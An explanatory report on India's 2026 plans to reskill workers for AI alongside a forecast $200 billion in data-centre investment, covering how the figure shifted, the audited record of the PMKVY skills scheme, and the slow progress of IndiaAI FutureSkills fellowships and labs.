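# India's plan to reskill its workforce for AI, announced with its $200 billion data centre target

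## What the IT minister said about data centres and reskilling in February 2026

India's plan to reskill its workforce for AI is a collection of courses, student fellowships, training centres and online platforms. Central government ministries run or fund many of them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, outlined the plan in an interview with the Associated Press on 17 February 2026, in which he also said India hoped for up to $200 billion of investment in data centres.

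Data centres and reskilling both matter to IT services, one of India's largest export industries. These exports exceed $220 billion, according to *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office. AI can now do part of the programming and support work behind them. On 1 February, the government's annual budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres. From 16 to 20 February, the government hosted the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw made most of his public statements on training.

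### The interview with the Associated Press

Vaishnaw answered the agency's questions by email. Roy (2026) reported in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* that India hoped for as much as $200 billion for data centres "over the next few years". Roy counted the plans of three American companies towards that sum. Google announced $15 billion over five years in October 2025, Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years that December, and Amazon has committed $35 billion by 2030. Together, the plans come to $67.5 billion, about a third of the $200 billion. Amazon's money is for expanding its business in India generally, so some of it may not go to data centres.

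Most of the interview concerned infrastructure, Indian-language AI models and India's part in setting international rules. Two sentences covered training. In one, Roy wrote that the government was "betting on reskilling its workforce" as concern grew worldwide that AI could disrupt white-collar and technology jobs. In the other, he paraphrased the minister as saying that New Delhi was "scaling AI education across universities, skilling programs and online platforms" to build a large pool of AI-ready talent.

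In the interview as published, the word "reskilling" is Roy's, and the statement attributed to Vaishnaw is about education. Reskilling is for people who already have jobs and may lose them, while AI education at a university is mostly for students. A government can greatly enlarge its talent pool through university education without retraining any employed programmers.

Vaishnaw named no scheme for any of the three channels and gave no budget, deadline or number of people to train. "Scaling" implies that the programmes already existed, and he may have been referring to either of two announcements he made in the weeks before the summit. On 6 January he launched a programme to give AI skills to one million young people and small entrepreneurs within a year, according to the state broadcaster's news service, News On AIR (2026). He also described a plan to offer structured AI training in 500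 universities, building on about 350 that already had digital and telecom laboratories, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit to Announce AI Model Launch, Infra for 500 Universities*. Neither is mainly for mid-career IT workers.

### Remarks at the summit

Vaishnaw gave more detail to the press at the summit, also on 17 February. *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026) contains edited excerpts of his summit remarks. He called the IT industry one of India's biggest strengths and argued that industry, academia and government have to manage technological change together. He said the government was working to retrain existing workers, create a new supply of talent and prepare the coming generations.

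As evidence for this, he said that more than 100 colleges were working with the IT industry to reskill talent. He also said that a programme he called "Future Skills", three years old by his account, was now used for AI-based reskilling. The Ministry of Education, he added, was revising course curricula with the All India Council for Technical Education (AICTE), which regulates engineering and other technical colleges. The Statesman's *India to add 20,000 GPUs soon, expand AI compute capacity* (2026) reported his remarks on Future Skills and the curricula the same day.

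These remarks include the name of a programme and a count of colleges, which the AP interview lacked. Vaishnaw did not say how many people those colleges had retrained, how long the courses lasted or who paid for them. A revised curriculum reaches students who will graduate some years from now, but does little for a software tester whose job is at risk this year. Business Today (2026) added, without giving figures, that the training would extend to urban and rural regions.

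Two days later, in his welcome address at the summit's inaugural session, Vaishnaw said, "We are also conscious of the challenges which are facing our IT industry," according to Outlook Business' *Govt Working to Upskill, Reskill It Talent Amid AI Challenges* (2026). To mitigate them, the government was working with industry and academia to "upskill, reskill and to build a new talent pipeline". Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw* (2026) printed the same sentence and no further detail. The address matters mainly because the minister in charge of the sector acknowledged that AI was a problem for Indian IT companies. He presented training as the remedy.

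The summit's organisers divided the discussions among seven working groups, which they called "chakras", and gave the human capital group the task of building an equitable system of AI reskilling, according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026).

### Several versions of the $200 billion

The investment figure predated the summit, and its meaning changed over the month. On 1 February, budget day, Vaishnaw attributed it to a single measure, the tax holiday, which he said in Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27* (2026) "will bring in investment up to $200 billion" and would create demand for related activities such as making AI servers and chips. He also said that India had the world's second-largest talent pool and could make the best use of it only with the right infrastructure. This was the closest he came in these statements to linking data centres with workers. He did not claim that data centres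 would hire the people whom AI displaced from IT companies.

On the same day he gave another interviewer a looser version. He said companies had announced $90 billion for AI data centres and cloud computing, and that he would not be surprised if the figure passed $200 billion "in the coming months" (Sharma, 2026, *Ashwini Vaishnaw expects AI and cloud investments to top $200 billion soon*). He repeated this on 7 February at an event held by the chip company Qualcomm. In this version, $200 billion is a level he expected total data centre investment to pass soon, whatever the cause.

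By 17 February the figure covered a longer period and had a wider scope. At the summit Vaishnaw spoke of more than $200 billion over two years across all "five layers of the AI stack": applications, models, computing power, infrastructure (which includes data centres) and energy. PIB and News On AIR's *India Expects Over $200 Billion AI Investment in Next Two Years* (2026) both reported the sum as investment in AI generally. ThePrint's *India to attract investments worth $200 billion in data centres* (2026) assigned all of it to data centres, although in the same article the minister refers to the five layers.

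The wider reading has better support because it matches the minister's remarks and the government's account of them. The AP's narrower version, in which data centres alone receive the money, is based on a paraphrase of an email. If the wider reading is right, data centres would receive less than $200 billion, but Vaishnaw did not say how much. Business Today reported only that a large portion would go into data centres, energy and advanced technology ventures.

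Journalists also disagreed about how firm the money was. Business Standard's *India eyeing $200 bn AI investments across stack layers in 2 yrs* (2026) referred to "investment commitments", but in the edited excerpts Vaishnaw calls the sum an "investment opportunity", a much weaker term. Kariappa (2026), in *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, cautioned that it was "not a single cheque" and described it as an expectation of capital inflows. The $200 billion is called a target for convenience, but in February it was a minister's forecast.

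### Money committed, announced and hoped for

At the Qualcomm event, Vaishnaw said that India had commitments of $70 billion and that, with other announcements, "the total is about 90 billion dollars" (The Sunday Guardian, 2026). According to PIB's budget explainer a week later, nearly $70 billion of investment was under way and an "additional" $90 billion in projects had been announced. The first account leaves about $110 billion of the $200 billion target still to find, and the second leaves about $40 billion.

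| | Vaishnaw, 7 February | PIB, 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Committed or under way | $70 billion | nearly $70 billion |
| Announced on top of that | about $20 billion | $90 billion |
| Both together | about $90 billion | about $160 billion |
| Still hoped for, to reach $200 billion | about $110 billion | about $40 billion |

The minister's count is safer to use because he did the addition aloud, and on 1 February he had also given $90 billion as the total of announcements so far. PIB's writers may have double-counted by adding one figure to another that already included it. On the minister's count, announced projects made up less than half of the $200 billion in early February.

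The $70 billion may not all have been spent. Vaishnaw said "committed", PIB's phrase was "already underway", and The Sunday Guardian's reporter wrote "invested so far". A company can commit money years before it pays a builder or hires a technician.

On 20 February Vaishnaw said that infrastructure pledges at the summit had passed $250 billion, according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026). Two Indian conglomerates account for most of that. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group planned to invest $100 billion by 2035, according to an official statement reported in The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026). Spread evenly, the two plans would bring in a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Pledges could therefore pass $200 billion within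 days while spending remained far behind the two-year forecast.

In August 2026 the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told his Japanese counterpart that India had "a commitment of about USD 200 billion" from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, according to The New Indian Express' *Goyal pitches India as data centre hub during Japan visit* (2026). A week later he described the investment as an expectation and gave no timetable, according to IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India's data centre industry* (2026). On 26 October he gave a period of seven to eight years, according to EconoTimes' *India's Goyal Cites $200 Billion in Data Center Investment Potential* (2026), which cited two Indian outlets. Spread over eight years, $200 billion is $25 billion a year, compared with $100 billion a year over Vaishnaw's two years. Estimates of how many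 people the data centres will employ, and how soon, depend heavily on which timetable the author assumes.

### Who runs the training

The three channels in the AP interview span three ministries, and Vaishnaw heads only one of them, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He also holds the railways and information portfolios. MeitY runs the IndiaAI Mission (the national AI programme) and the National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT), which has its own training centres.

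When Vaishnaw spoke of universities and skilling programmes, he was speaking largely about the work of other ministries. The Ministry of Education, under Dharmendra Pradhan, is responsible for universities and schools. The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship (MSDE) is responsible for general vocational training. Its minister, Jayant Chaudhary, is also a junior minister for education (Ministry of Education, 2026). MSDE runs Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), the central government's main short-term skills scheme since 2015. Its remit also covers the Industrial Training Institutes (ITIs), vocational schools that teach trades after secondary school.

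Two MeitY programmes have almost the same name. IndiaAI FutureSkills is the talent component of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. It pays for courses, for training rooms called Data and AI Labs in smaller cities, and for fellowships. The fellowships go to engineering students who work on AI projects, according to Outlook Business' *Tech Industry Has Freedom To Shape Academic Curriculum For AI*. FutureSkills Prime is an older online platform for IT skills, which MeitY runs with Nasscom, the IT industry's trade body. Vaishnaw was probably referring to FutureSkills Prime when he mentioned a "Future Skills" programme at the summit, since he spoke of three years and the IndiaAI Mission was less than two years old. He did not give the full name, and press reports repeated the short one.

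### Units, budgets and ways of counting people

Indian officials count in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so the million young people of the January launch were "ten lakh" in the original report. At the July 2026 rate of 96 rupees to the dollar, Rs 100 crore is about $10 million. Another explainer from PIB (2026) gives the IndiaAI Mission's five-year outlay as Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about $1.1 billion, for all seven of its components, including training.

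Each scheme has three budget figures for every financial year, which runs from April to March. The budget estimate is what parliament approves at the start, the revised estimate is the government's correction during the year, and the actual is what the government spent. The actual can be much smaller than the budget estimate, so funds announced in February are weak evidence of training by the following March.

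Upskilling means training workers to do their current job better or with new tools, as when a programmer learns to direct an AI coding assistant. Reskilling means training them for a different job, as when the same programmer learns to maintain a data centre's cooling system. Reskilling generally takes longer and costs more. Vaishnaw used the two words together at the summit and did not say how much of the effort would go to each.

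Officials can measure a programme's reach by counting the people who enrol, complete the course, pass an assessment and gain a certificate, or find a job afterwards (are "placed", in Indian usage). The numbers usually shrink at each step, and the first drop can be very steep for free online courses. The January promise was that ten lakh people "will receive AI skills" within a year. If ten lakh enrol and one lakh finish, the government could report success by counting enrolments, though it would have reached only a tenth of its goal by completions.

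## India's earlier mass training schemes and their results

PMKVY provides the longest large-scale record of outcomes for Indians who enrol in short government training courses. The scheme trained 16.4 million people and certified 12.9 million between its launch in July 2015 and the end of 2025, according to *Viksit Bharat needs skilled India, not just certified India* (Tiwari, 2026). It is now in its fourth phase and offers more than 600 courses on newer technologies, including AI.

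### How PMKVY works

The scheme's main operator is the National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC), a non-profit company. The government holds 49 per cent of its shares, and industry bodies, including Nasscom, hold the rest. *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), a report on the first three phases by the national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, gives the fullest description of the procedure.

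A company, trust or public institute first registers as a training provider on an online portal. NSDC checks the documents for each of its centres and sends a third party to inspect the premises. NSDC and the Sector Skill Council, an industry-led body for a field such as retail or IT, then approve the centre. An approved centre is not guaranteed any trainees, because the ministry's committees allot each provider a target, which is the number of people it may train at public expense. Since 2018 providers have had to bid for targets, and they are judged partly on past performance.

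Trainees register on the same portal and choose a job role, each with its own minimum age and education requirements. The main option for newcomers is short-term training, intended for unemployed people and those who left school or college early. It takes 200 to 600 hours over up to six months. Special projects offer similar training to people in particular regions or social groups.

Recognition of prior learning (RPL) is for people who already have a skill. After an orientation of at most 80 hours, an assessor tests and certifies them. The Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship's *PM Kaushal Vikas Yojna (PMKVY) 4.0* (2026), a parliamentary reply of 11 February 2026, describes RPL as the scheme's "up-skilling and re-skilling" part. A government count of reskilled workers can therefore include people certified for skills they already had. By the end of 2025, the total for RPL was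 5.7 million workers, according to the ministry's *Recognition of Prior Learning Component of PMKVY* (2026).

At the end of a short course, the Sector Skill Council appoints an agency to assess trainees with at least 70 per cent attendance. The agency should upload the results within seven days, and trainees who pass receive a certificate.

The government has changed how it pays for training from phase to phase. In the first phase it paid successful trainees directly, on average Rs 8,000 ($83) for a course and Rs 2,200 ($23) for recognition of prior learning (RPL). From the second phase it paid the training provider in three instalments: 50 per cent after enrolment, 30 per cent after certification and 20 per cent on proof of a job. In the third phase the instalments were 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

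Providers submitted documents such as the trainee's appointment letter, salary slips and bank statements to prove a placement. For self-employment, a declaration signed by the trainee was enough, and the guidelines did not specify which job roles could count. Self-employed tailors account for a tenth of all reported placements.

### Results and spending in the first three phases

| Phase | Trained | Certified | Certified in short-term training and special projects | Placed | Placement rate | Spent (Rs crore) |
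|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2015–16) | 1.99 million | 1.45 million | 1.33 million | 0.22 million | 17% | 1,174 |
| 2.0 (2016–21) | 11.00 million | 9.16 million | 4.04 million | 2.06 million | 51% | 7,521 |
| 3.0 (2021–22) | 0.74 million | 0.43 million | 0.25 million | 0.03 million | 13% | 565 |
| All three | 13.72 million | 11.04 million | 5.61 million | 2.32 million | 41% | 9,261 |

These figures come from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The placement rate is the share of people certified in short-term training and special projects who had a reported job. The total spending of about $965 million works out to roughly Rs 8,400 ($87) per certificate and about Rs 40,000 ($416) per reported job. The second figure overstates the cost of each job because some of the money went to recognition of prior learning (RPL), which does not aim at placement.

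Press reports often give a much lower rate for the same three phases. Business Standard's *Only 22% of candidates trained under PMKVY secured employment, shows data* divides 2.4 million placements by all 11.1 million certificates, including those for RPL. Kashmir Life's *Over 1.22 Lakh Candidates Trained Under PMKVY in Jammu Kashmir* puts the number of people certified in short-term training at 5.69 million, and dividing by that number gives a rate of 43 per cent. The higher figure is fairer, since most people who seek recognition of an existing skill are not looking for a first job. Even so, more than half of those certified in short-term training had no reported job.

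Almost half of the certificates were for recognition of prior learning (RPL), partly because it is cheap. In June 2018 the scheme's steering committee learned that meeting the original target for short-term training would cost another Rs 6,600 crore ($688 million). It cut that target for the centrally run part of the scheme from 3.95 million people to just under 3 million and raised the RPL target from 4 million to 6.8 million. The ministry told the auditors that it also wanted to reach the many workers who had no certificate. The change kept the number of certificates high, but fewer people learned something new.

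PMKVY's IT training was mostly for clerical work. Of about 308,000 people certified in IT roles, 64 per cent qualified as data entry operators. The placement rate for IT courses was 42 per cent, close to the average for all fields. This rate is a poor guide to how experienced programmers would fare after retraining.

Two rural programmes report better results than PMKVY. About a third of trainees in Deen Dayal Upadhyaya Grameen Kaushalya Yojana, the rural development ministry's skills scheme, had no placement, according to Hindustan Times' *A third of skilling scheme trainees remain unplaced* (2026). Rural Self Employment Training Institutes had trained 6.2 million people, of whom 4.5 million had settled in self-employment. The programmes may define success differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable with PMKVY's.

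### What the national auditor found

The audit covered July 2015 to March 2022, and the government laid it before Parliament on 18 December 2025, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's press release *CAG Audit Report on Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). The auditors analysed the scheme's database and examined records in eight states. In the second half of 2022 they selected 90 centres with courses under way in seven of those states and surveyed 1,045 trainees. They later checked some data from the fourth phase, up to October 2024, but did not audit how that phase was working.

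For 94.5 per cent of the 9.6 million people certified in the scheme's second and third phases, the bank account field was blank or filled with zeros or similar placeholders. The records listed 53 email addresses for 4.4 million candidates. The ministry replied that it had made bank details optional because of practical problems, that it paid people through accounts linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number, and that many informal workers had no email address. But by October 2024, more than 3.4 million certified people had still not received the Rs 500 the scheme owed them.

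The gaps also made it hard to ask trainees what the course had done for them. The auditors tried to contact 4,330 people certified between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the emails were not delivered, and the auditors received only 171 responses, 131 of which came from one shared address or from the training providers' addresses.

Mobile number records had improved by the fourth phase. Among 945,000 people certified by October 2024, the auditors found 175 invalid numbers and 2,263 repeated ones. Email addresses were still missing for more than 272,000.

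In job roles that required at least ninth-grade schooling, 13 per cent of certified candidates had less education than required, and the portal had no education record for another 11 per cent. The portal also did not record whether trainees were unemployed or had dropped out of school, so nobody could verify that the scheme reached the people it was for. The ministry said that providers were responsible for screening candidates and that the fourth phase would include automatic checks, but the auditors still found ineligible candidates in the data from that phase.

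Only 13 per cent of the groups of trainees that should have used biometric attendance, such as fingerprint scans, from April 2018 did so. The ministry blamed difficulty buying devices, poor connections and COVID-19, and said that 85 per cent of candidates had registered for biometric attendance by January 2025.

In the eight states, half of all batches received their final certification late, in one case by 1,257 days. In Bihar, Odisha and Rajasthan, agencies assessed trainees whose attendance was too low. The ministry cited manual attendance during the pandemic and delays in updating the portal. In February 2025 it issued a new assessment procedure.

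The most serious problems were in a type of Recognition of Prior Learning (RPL) that let "best-in-class employers" certify their own staff without any training. It produced 1.26 million certificates at a cost of Rs 168 crore ($17.5 million). One of these employers, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 people as its employees, though its LinkedIn page listed a staff of two to ten. It also submitted the same photographs for batches in different states. Another body supplied altered press cuttings, including one that gave an event the impossible date of 31 February 2020.

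NSDC's own inspections would not have caught much of this. Of 1,463 inspection reports the auditors examined, 84 per cent had no location data, and one inspector reported 19 visits across eight states on a single day. The ministry attributed the duplicate photographs to human error and the same-day visits to inspectors sharing a login. It argued that there was no financial irregularity, because each candidate received only one payment. The auditors rejected this argument because a payment does not prove that an assessment took place. The ministry has dropped this type of RPL from the fourth phase.

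In Kerala, the auditors checked two training providers' claims of 49 job placements with the three companies named as employers. The companies confirmed five and said they had not issued the letters and wage slips submitted for the others. The state government recovered Rs 22.33 lakh (about $23,000) and blacklisted both providers. Forty-nine claims in one state are too few to estimate what share of placements reported nationally is false, but they show that a provider could obtain the last instalment with forged papers.

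In the state-run part of the scheme, placement rates ranged from 49 per cent in Assam to 0.7 per cent in Rajasthan. The central database listed 12,616 placements for Uttar Pradesh that the state agency had no record of. The ministry told the auditors that economic uncertainty after COVID-19 had kept placements low. But in July 2022 it had written to NSDC that the main cause was choosing job roles without studying skill gaps or market demand.

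The ministry has since told Parliament that it has blacklisted 178 training centres and that there are 41 police cases, according to Careers360's *PMKVY 4.0*.

### How payment rules affect training centres

Most providers are private organisations, which have reason to concentrate on whatever the government pays for. Suppose the fee is Rs 10,000 per trainee and a centre enrols 100 people, of whom 70 gain certificates and 30 find jobs. The table compares this centre's income with that of one that enrols and certifies the same numbers but places nobody in a job.

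| Payment rule | Income with 30 placements | Income with none | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% enrolment, 30% certificate, 20% job | Rs 770,000 | Rs 710,000 | 8% |
| 40% enrolment, 30% certificate, 30% job | Rs 700,000 | Rs 610,000 | 13% |
| Job only | Rs 300,000 | nothing | 100% |

Under the first rule, a centre earns Rs 2,000 for finding a trainee a job. If visiting employers, arranging interviews and following up cost more than that, the centre does better by recruiting another trainee, who brings in Rs 5,000 on enrolment alone. Paying for enrolment and certificates also favours courses that are easy to fill and easy to pass. In Bihar, the state skills agency paid a first instalment of Rs 5.72 lakh (about $6,000) for four batches at a centre that the auditors had already found closed.

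Paying centres only for job placements would give them a strong reason to study the local labour market before choosing a course. It would also encourage them to turn away the people who are hardest to place, such as those with little schooling. Small providers might not survive the months between paying a trainer and being paid themselves. Centres would also have a reason to forge job letters, since each one would earn the full fee. A scheme that pays for placements therefore needs independent checks with employers, ideally some months after the trainee starts work.

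The results from the three phases do not show how much holding back part of the fee affects placement. Placement rose to 51 per cent when the government began to hold back a fifth of the fee, and fell to 13 per cent in the third phase, when the share held back was larger. But the third phase was also short and ran during the pandemic, and the government chose the job roles in much the same way as before.

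### The fourth phase, from enrolment to placement

The government separated placement from the scheme in the fourth phase, which began in the financial year 2022–23. According to the guidelines, as reported by Careers360, the change was meant to let trainees choose their own careers and to encourage entrepreneurship. The junior minister for skills, Jayant Chaudhary, told Parliament in July 2026 that the government does not monitor placements in this phase (IANS, *Nearly 1.11 crore candidates certified under PMKVY 1.0-3.0*, 2026). Instead, it follows candidates for a year after certification to see whether they are working or studying.

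The scheme's public dashboard nevertheless includes a placement count, which Business Standard's *Only 7% of candidates placed after PMKVY training, shows data* (2026) reported as of 28 August 2026. The data almost certainly cover only the fourth phase, although the article describes them as covering several. The totals are close to those the ministry gave for the fourth phase alone eight months earlier, and far below the 13.7 million people trained in the first three.

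| Stage | People | Out of every 1,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 3.54 million | 1,000 |
| Trained | 2.85 million | 805 |
| Assessed | 2.04 million | 576 |
| Certified | 1.95 million | 551 |
| Placed | 200,224 | 57 |

Of every 1,000 people who enrolled, 193 dropped out and another 229 finished training but were not assessed, though some of them may have been waiting for an assessment. Of those assessed, 96 per cent gained a certificate. The largest drop came after certification, with about one reported job for every ten certificates.

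The dashboard probably misses many jobs, because the government no longer requires placement reporting. The headline figure, that 7 per cent of all people trained have a recorded placement, is therefore not directly comparable with the 41 per cent in the earlier phases. The data are still useful for comparing sectors. Among the largest, telecom had the highest recorded placement rate, at 17.5 per cent, and management the lowest, at 1.1 per cent. In IT and related services, 26 per cent of those who enrolled dropped out, compared with 19 per cent across the scheme.

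About 544,000 people had trained for "new-age and futuristic" job roles by June 2026, according to Kashmir Life. That is roughly a fifth of everyone trained in this phase. The category includes drones, electric vehicles and green energy as well as AI, so the number who studied AI is smaller.

Training also fell sharply just before the government presented its plans at the AI summit. According to *PMKVY 4.0* (Chettri, 2026), the scheme trained 2.04 million people in 2024–25 but only 153,000 in 2025–26. It certified 305,000 people in 2025–26, against a target of 3 million. Certificates outnumbered trainees that year, presumably because many people who had trained earlier were not assessed until then.

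Spending fell along with intake. The budget estimate for 2025–26 fell from Rs 1,915 crore ($199 million) to a revised Rs 1,100 crore, and the ministry released Rs 266 crore ($28 million), or 14 per cent of the original estimate. The largest short-term programme was near the end of a year in which its intake had dropped by more than 90 per cent when Vaishnaw spoke in February 2026 of scaling AI education through skilling programmes.

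### Measuring the effect of training

A placement rate does not measure a course's effect, because some trainees would have found work without it. To estimate that effect, researchers need a controlled study that compares applicants who received a place, preferably by lottery, with similar applicants who did not, and tracks both groups' employment and earnings long enough to see whether any gain lasts.

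The ministry has relied on weaker evidence. In December 2025 it cited an evaluation in which 70.5 per cent of surveyed candidates had been placed in the sector they wanted, according to News On AIR's *Over 53 Lakh candidates trained under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). Tiwari attributes this finding to the Indian Institute of Public Administration and adds that NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, found 94 per cent of surveyed employers willing to hire more PMKVY trainees. The 70.5 per cent figure is far higher than the overall placement rate in any of the first three phases, perhaps partly because people with jobs are easier to trace and more willing to answer. Neither survey had a comparison group, so neither can show whether the training raised anyone's chance of employment or their pay.

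Formal training is still rare in India after a decade of PMKVY. The official Periodic Labour Force Survey for 2025, which Tiwari quotes, found that 4.2 per cent of people aged 15 to 59, and 5 per cent of those aged 15 to 29, had received formal vocational or technical training or were receiving it. These figures include people who do not work. For the workforce alone, the government's Economic Survey gave a figure of 4.1 per cent for 2023–24 and reported that 65.3 per cent had no vocational training. The remaining 31 per cent or so had presumably learned informally, for example on the job.

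India's 2015 national skills policy estimated that 298 million existing workers would need reskilling or upskilling by 2022, as well as training for 105 million newcomers. The combined target for PMKVY's first three phases was 13.2 million people. More than 20 other central ministries ran their own skills schemes, but MSDE could not give the auditors data on how many people those schemes had trained.

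## The IndiaAI Mission's talent goals and progress, 2024 to 2026

IndiaAI FutureSkills, the talent component of the IndiaAI Mission, is much smaller than PMKVY and covers only AI. It has Rs 882.94 crore ($92 million) to fund fellowships for 13,500 students and set up 570 Data and AI Labs. By 2026 it had selected fewer than 700 fellows and launched 31 labs, about 5 per cent of each target.

### Training's share of the Mission's budget

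The Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024. *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, a statement on the prime minister's website, PMIndia, lists attracting AI talent among its aims, along with wider access to computing, better data and money for start-ups. Sachdeva, writing for the Impact and Policy Research Institute (IMPRI), an Indian think tank, uses a ministry reply to Parliament to show how the Mission's money is divided.

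| Component | Rs crore | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
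| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Computing receives more than five times as much as training. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, another think tank, has observed that the other components do not seem to get much funding. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) took up Reddy's analysis and argued that the Mission's problem is what it funds, not how much it spends. Sahdev's test for a subsidy is whether the same thing would happen without public money, and he argues that computing fails it because its price falls every year whatever India does.

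Sahdev would prefer the money to go to Indian-language data and does not discuss training, but the same test applies to training. A fellowship adds to India's supply of AI specialists only if the student would otherwise have studied something else, left research or gone abroad, so the effect of fellowships depends largely on who receives them.

The Mission is due to last five years, but FutureSkills has eight years of funding, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report on MeitY's budget by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The longer period is probably meant for doctoral students, since those who start in the Mission's fifth year will need support for several years after it ends. FutureSkills funding averages about Rs 110 crore ($11.5 million) a year over the eight years. MeitY's separate skill development scheme received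 Rs 600 crore for 2026–27.

### Who can receive a fellowship

The fellowships go only to full-time students who work on AI as part of a degree, so an employed programmer who wants to retrain would have to return to full-time study to get one. Undergraduates receive Rs 1 lakh ($1,040) and postgraduates Rs 2 lakh ($2,080). Students apply on the IndiaAI website.

The Mission's overall targets are 8,000 B.Tech (bachelor's in engineering) students, 5,000 M.Tech (master's) students, and 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The ministry has since widened eligibility. Its 2025–26 targets are for undergraduates and postgraduates, with no subject specified, and students on dual-degree courses (a combined bachelor's and master's) can now also apply through the website.

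Sachdeva writes that only students at the top 50 institutions in the National Institutional Ranking Framework, the government's university ranking, are eligible, although the original intention was to favour less prestigious colleges. The limit may be looser, since Shine's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*, another policy paper for IMPRI, reports that 73 institutes were taking on doctoral fellows by July 2025. The ranking has separate lists for engineering, research and other categories, so the top 50 places on several lists could together cover more than 50 institutions.

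Even so, a ranking rule directs the money to students who already have good teachers and good prospects. Many of them would probably have done an AI project without the grant. The rule is easier to defend for doctoral students, because they need supervisors active in AI research and India has few outside its leading institutions. For undergraduates, it excludes the colleges where Rs 1 lakh might make the most difference. Sachdeva recommends admitting state and central universities that meet basic criteria and simplifying the application process.

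### Fellows selected so far

| | Undergraduate | Postgraduate | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 130 | 40 | – | 170 |
| July 2025 | – | – | – | over 200 |
| 2026 | 288 | 145 | 228 | 661 |
| Later count | – | – | – | 686 |
| Final target | 8,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 13,500 |

The July 2025 figure comes from Shine and the 2026 breakdown from Sachdeva, who took it from the fellowship website. Sachdeva gives the total as 680, 19 more than the sum of the three levels. The other 19 may be dual-degree students, who have their own category on the website.

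The programme had reached 46 per cent of its doctoral target, but only 3.6 per cent of its undergraduate target and 2.9 per cent of its postgraduate target. It could meet its doctoral target well before its funding runs out.

Selection at the other two levels would have to speed up several times over. The programme selected 288 undergraduate fellows in roughly its first two years. To reach 8,000 by early 2032, when its eight years of funding end, it would need to select about 1,350 a year from mid-2026. If selection has to stop with the rest of the Mission in early 2029, it would need nearly 2,900 a year.

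The ministry's annual targets for 2025–26 were lower, at 400 undergraduates, 500 postgraduates, 100 doctoral students and 120 labs, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

| | Target for 2025–26 | Total since the Mission began | Total as a share of the one-year target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 400 | 288 | 72% |
| Postgraduates | 500 | 145 | 29% |
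| Doctoral students | 100 | 228 | 228% |
| Labs | 120 | 31 | 26% |

This comparison overstates the programme's progress, because it measures everything achieved since 2024 against a single year's target. At least 130 of the undergraduates and 40 of the postgraduates had their fellowships before the year began. Without them, the programme reached at most 40 per cent of its undergraduate target and 21 per cent of its postgraduate target. The ministry told the committee that it had already achieved "many" of the Mission's targets for the year and was working on the rest. That may be true of the Mission as a whole, but FutureSkills had met only its target for doctoral students.

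The Mission had enough money for the fellowships. Funding 400 undergraduates and 500 postgraduates would cost Rs 14 crore ($1.5 million), less than 2 per cent of even its reduced budget that year. The ranking rule and the application process are more likely causes of the shortfall, since few eligible students would turn down a grant they knew about and could easily apply for.

### What the labs teach and cost

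Students at the Data and AI Labs practise on AI tools and datasets and take courses suited to beginners. Shine describes the labs as a network with several kinds of host.

NIELIT has 27 labs in cities such as Patna, Lucknow, Gorakhpur and Shimla. Its lab in Delhi is the model for the rest. The chip company Intel has helped set up three more, in Mhow in Madhya Pradesh, Mokokchung in Nagaland and Mohali in Punjab, and provides AI tools and equipment for them. Most of the network is to be in existing ITIs and polytechnics, which state governments nominate.

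The labs offer four courses:

- basic concepts of AI and data science
- data annotation, or labelling text, images, sound and video so that an AI model can learn from them
- data curation, or selecting, cleaning and organising data, using the programming language Python
- principles of ethical and responsible AI.

The National Council for Vocational Education and Training, which regulates vocational qualifications, recognises all four. The material could prepare a school leaver for a first job in data work, but an experienced software engineer would probably find most of it basic.

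Each NIELIT lab can receive Rs 68.98 lakh ($72,000) over three years. Shine considers the shortage of trained instructors as serious as any lack of equipment. Power cuts and poor internet connections are further risks in the smaller cities. Shine also criticises the absence of reserved places for women and for disadvantaged castes and tribes.

### Labs planned, approved and launched

The planned total of 570 labs matches the 27 NIELIT labs plus 543 in ITIs and polytechnics. By the time of Shine's paper, states had nominated 174 ITIs and polytechnics. According to Sachdeva, the government has since approved all 543, in every state and union territory. Approval allows an institution to set up a lab, but it must still equip a room and find an instructor before it can enrol anyone.

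Only 31 labs had launched. These were probably the 27 NIELIT labs, the three set up with Intel and the model lab in Delhi, in which case none of the 543 labs had opened.

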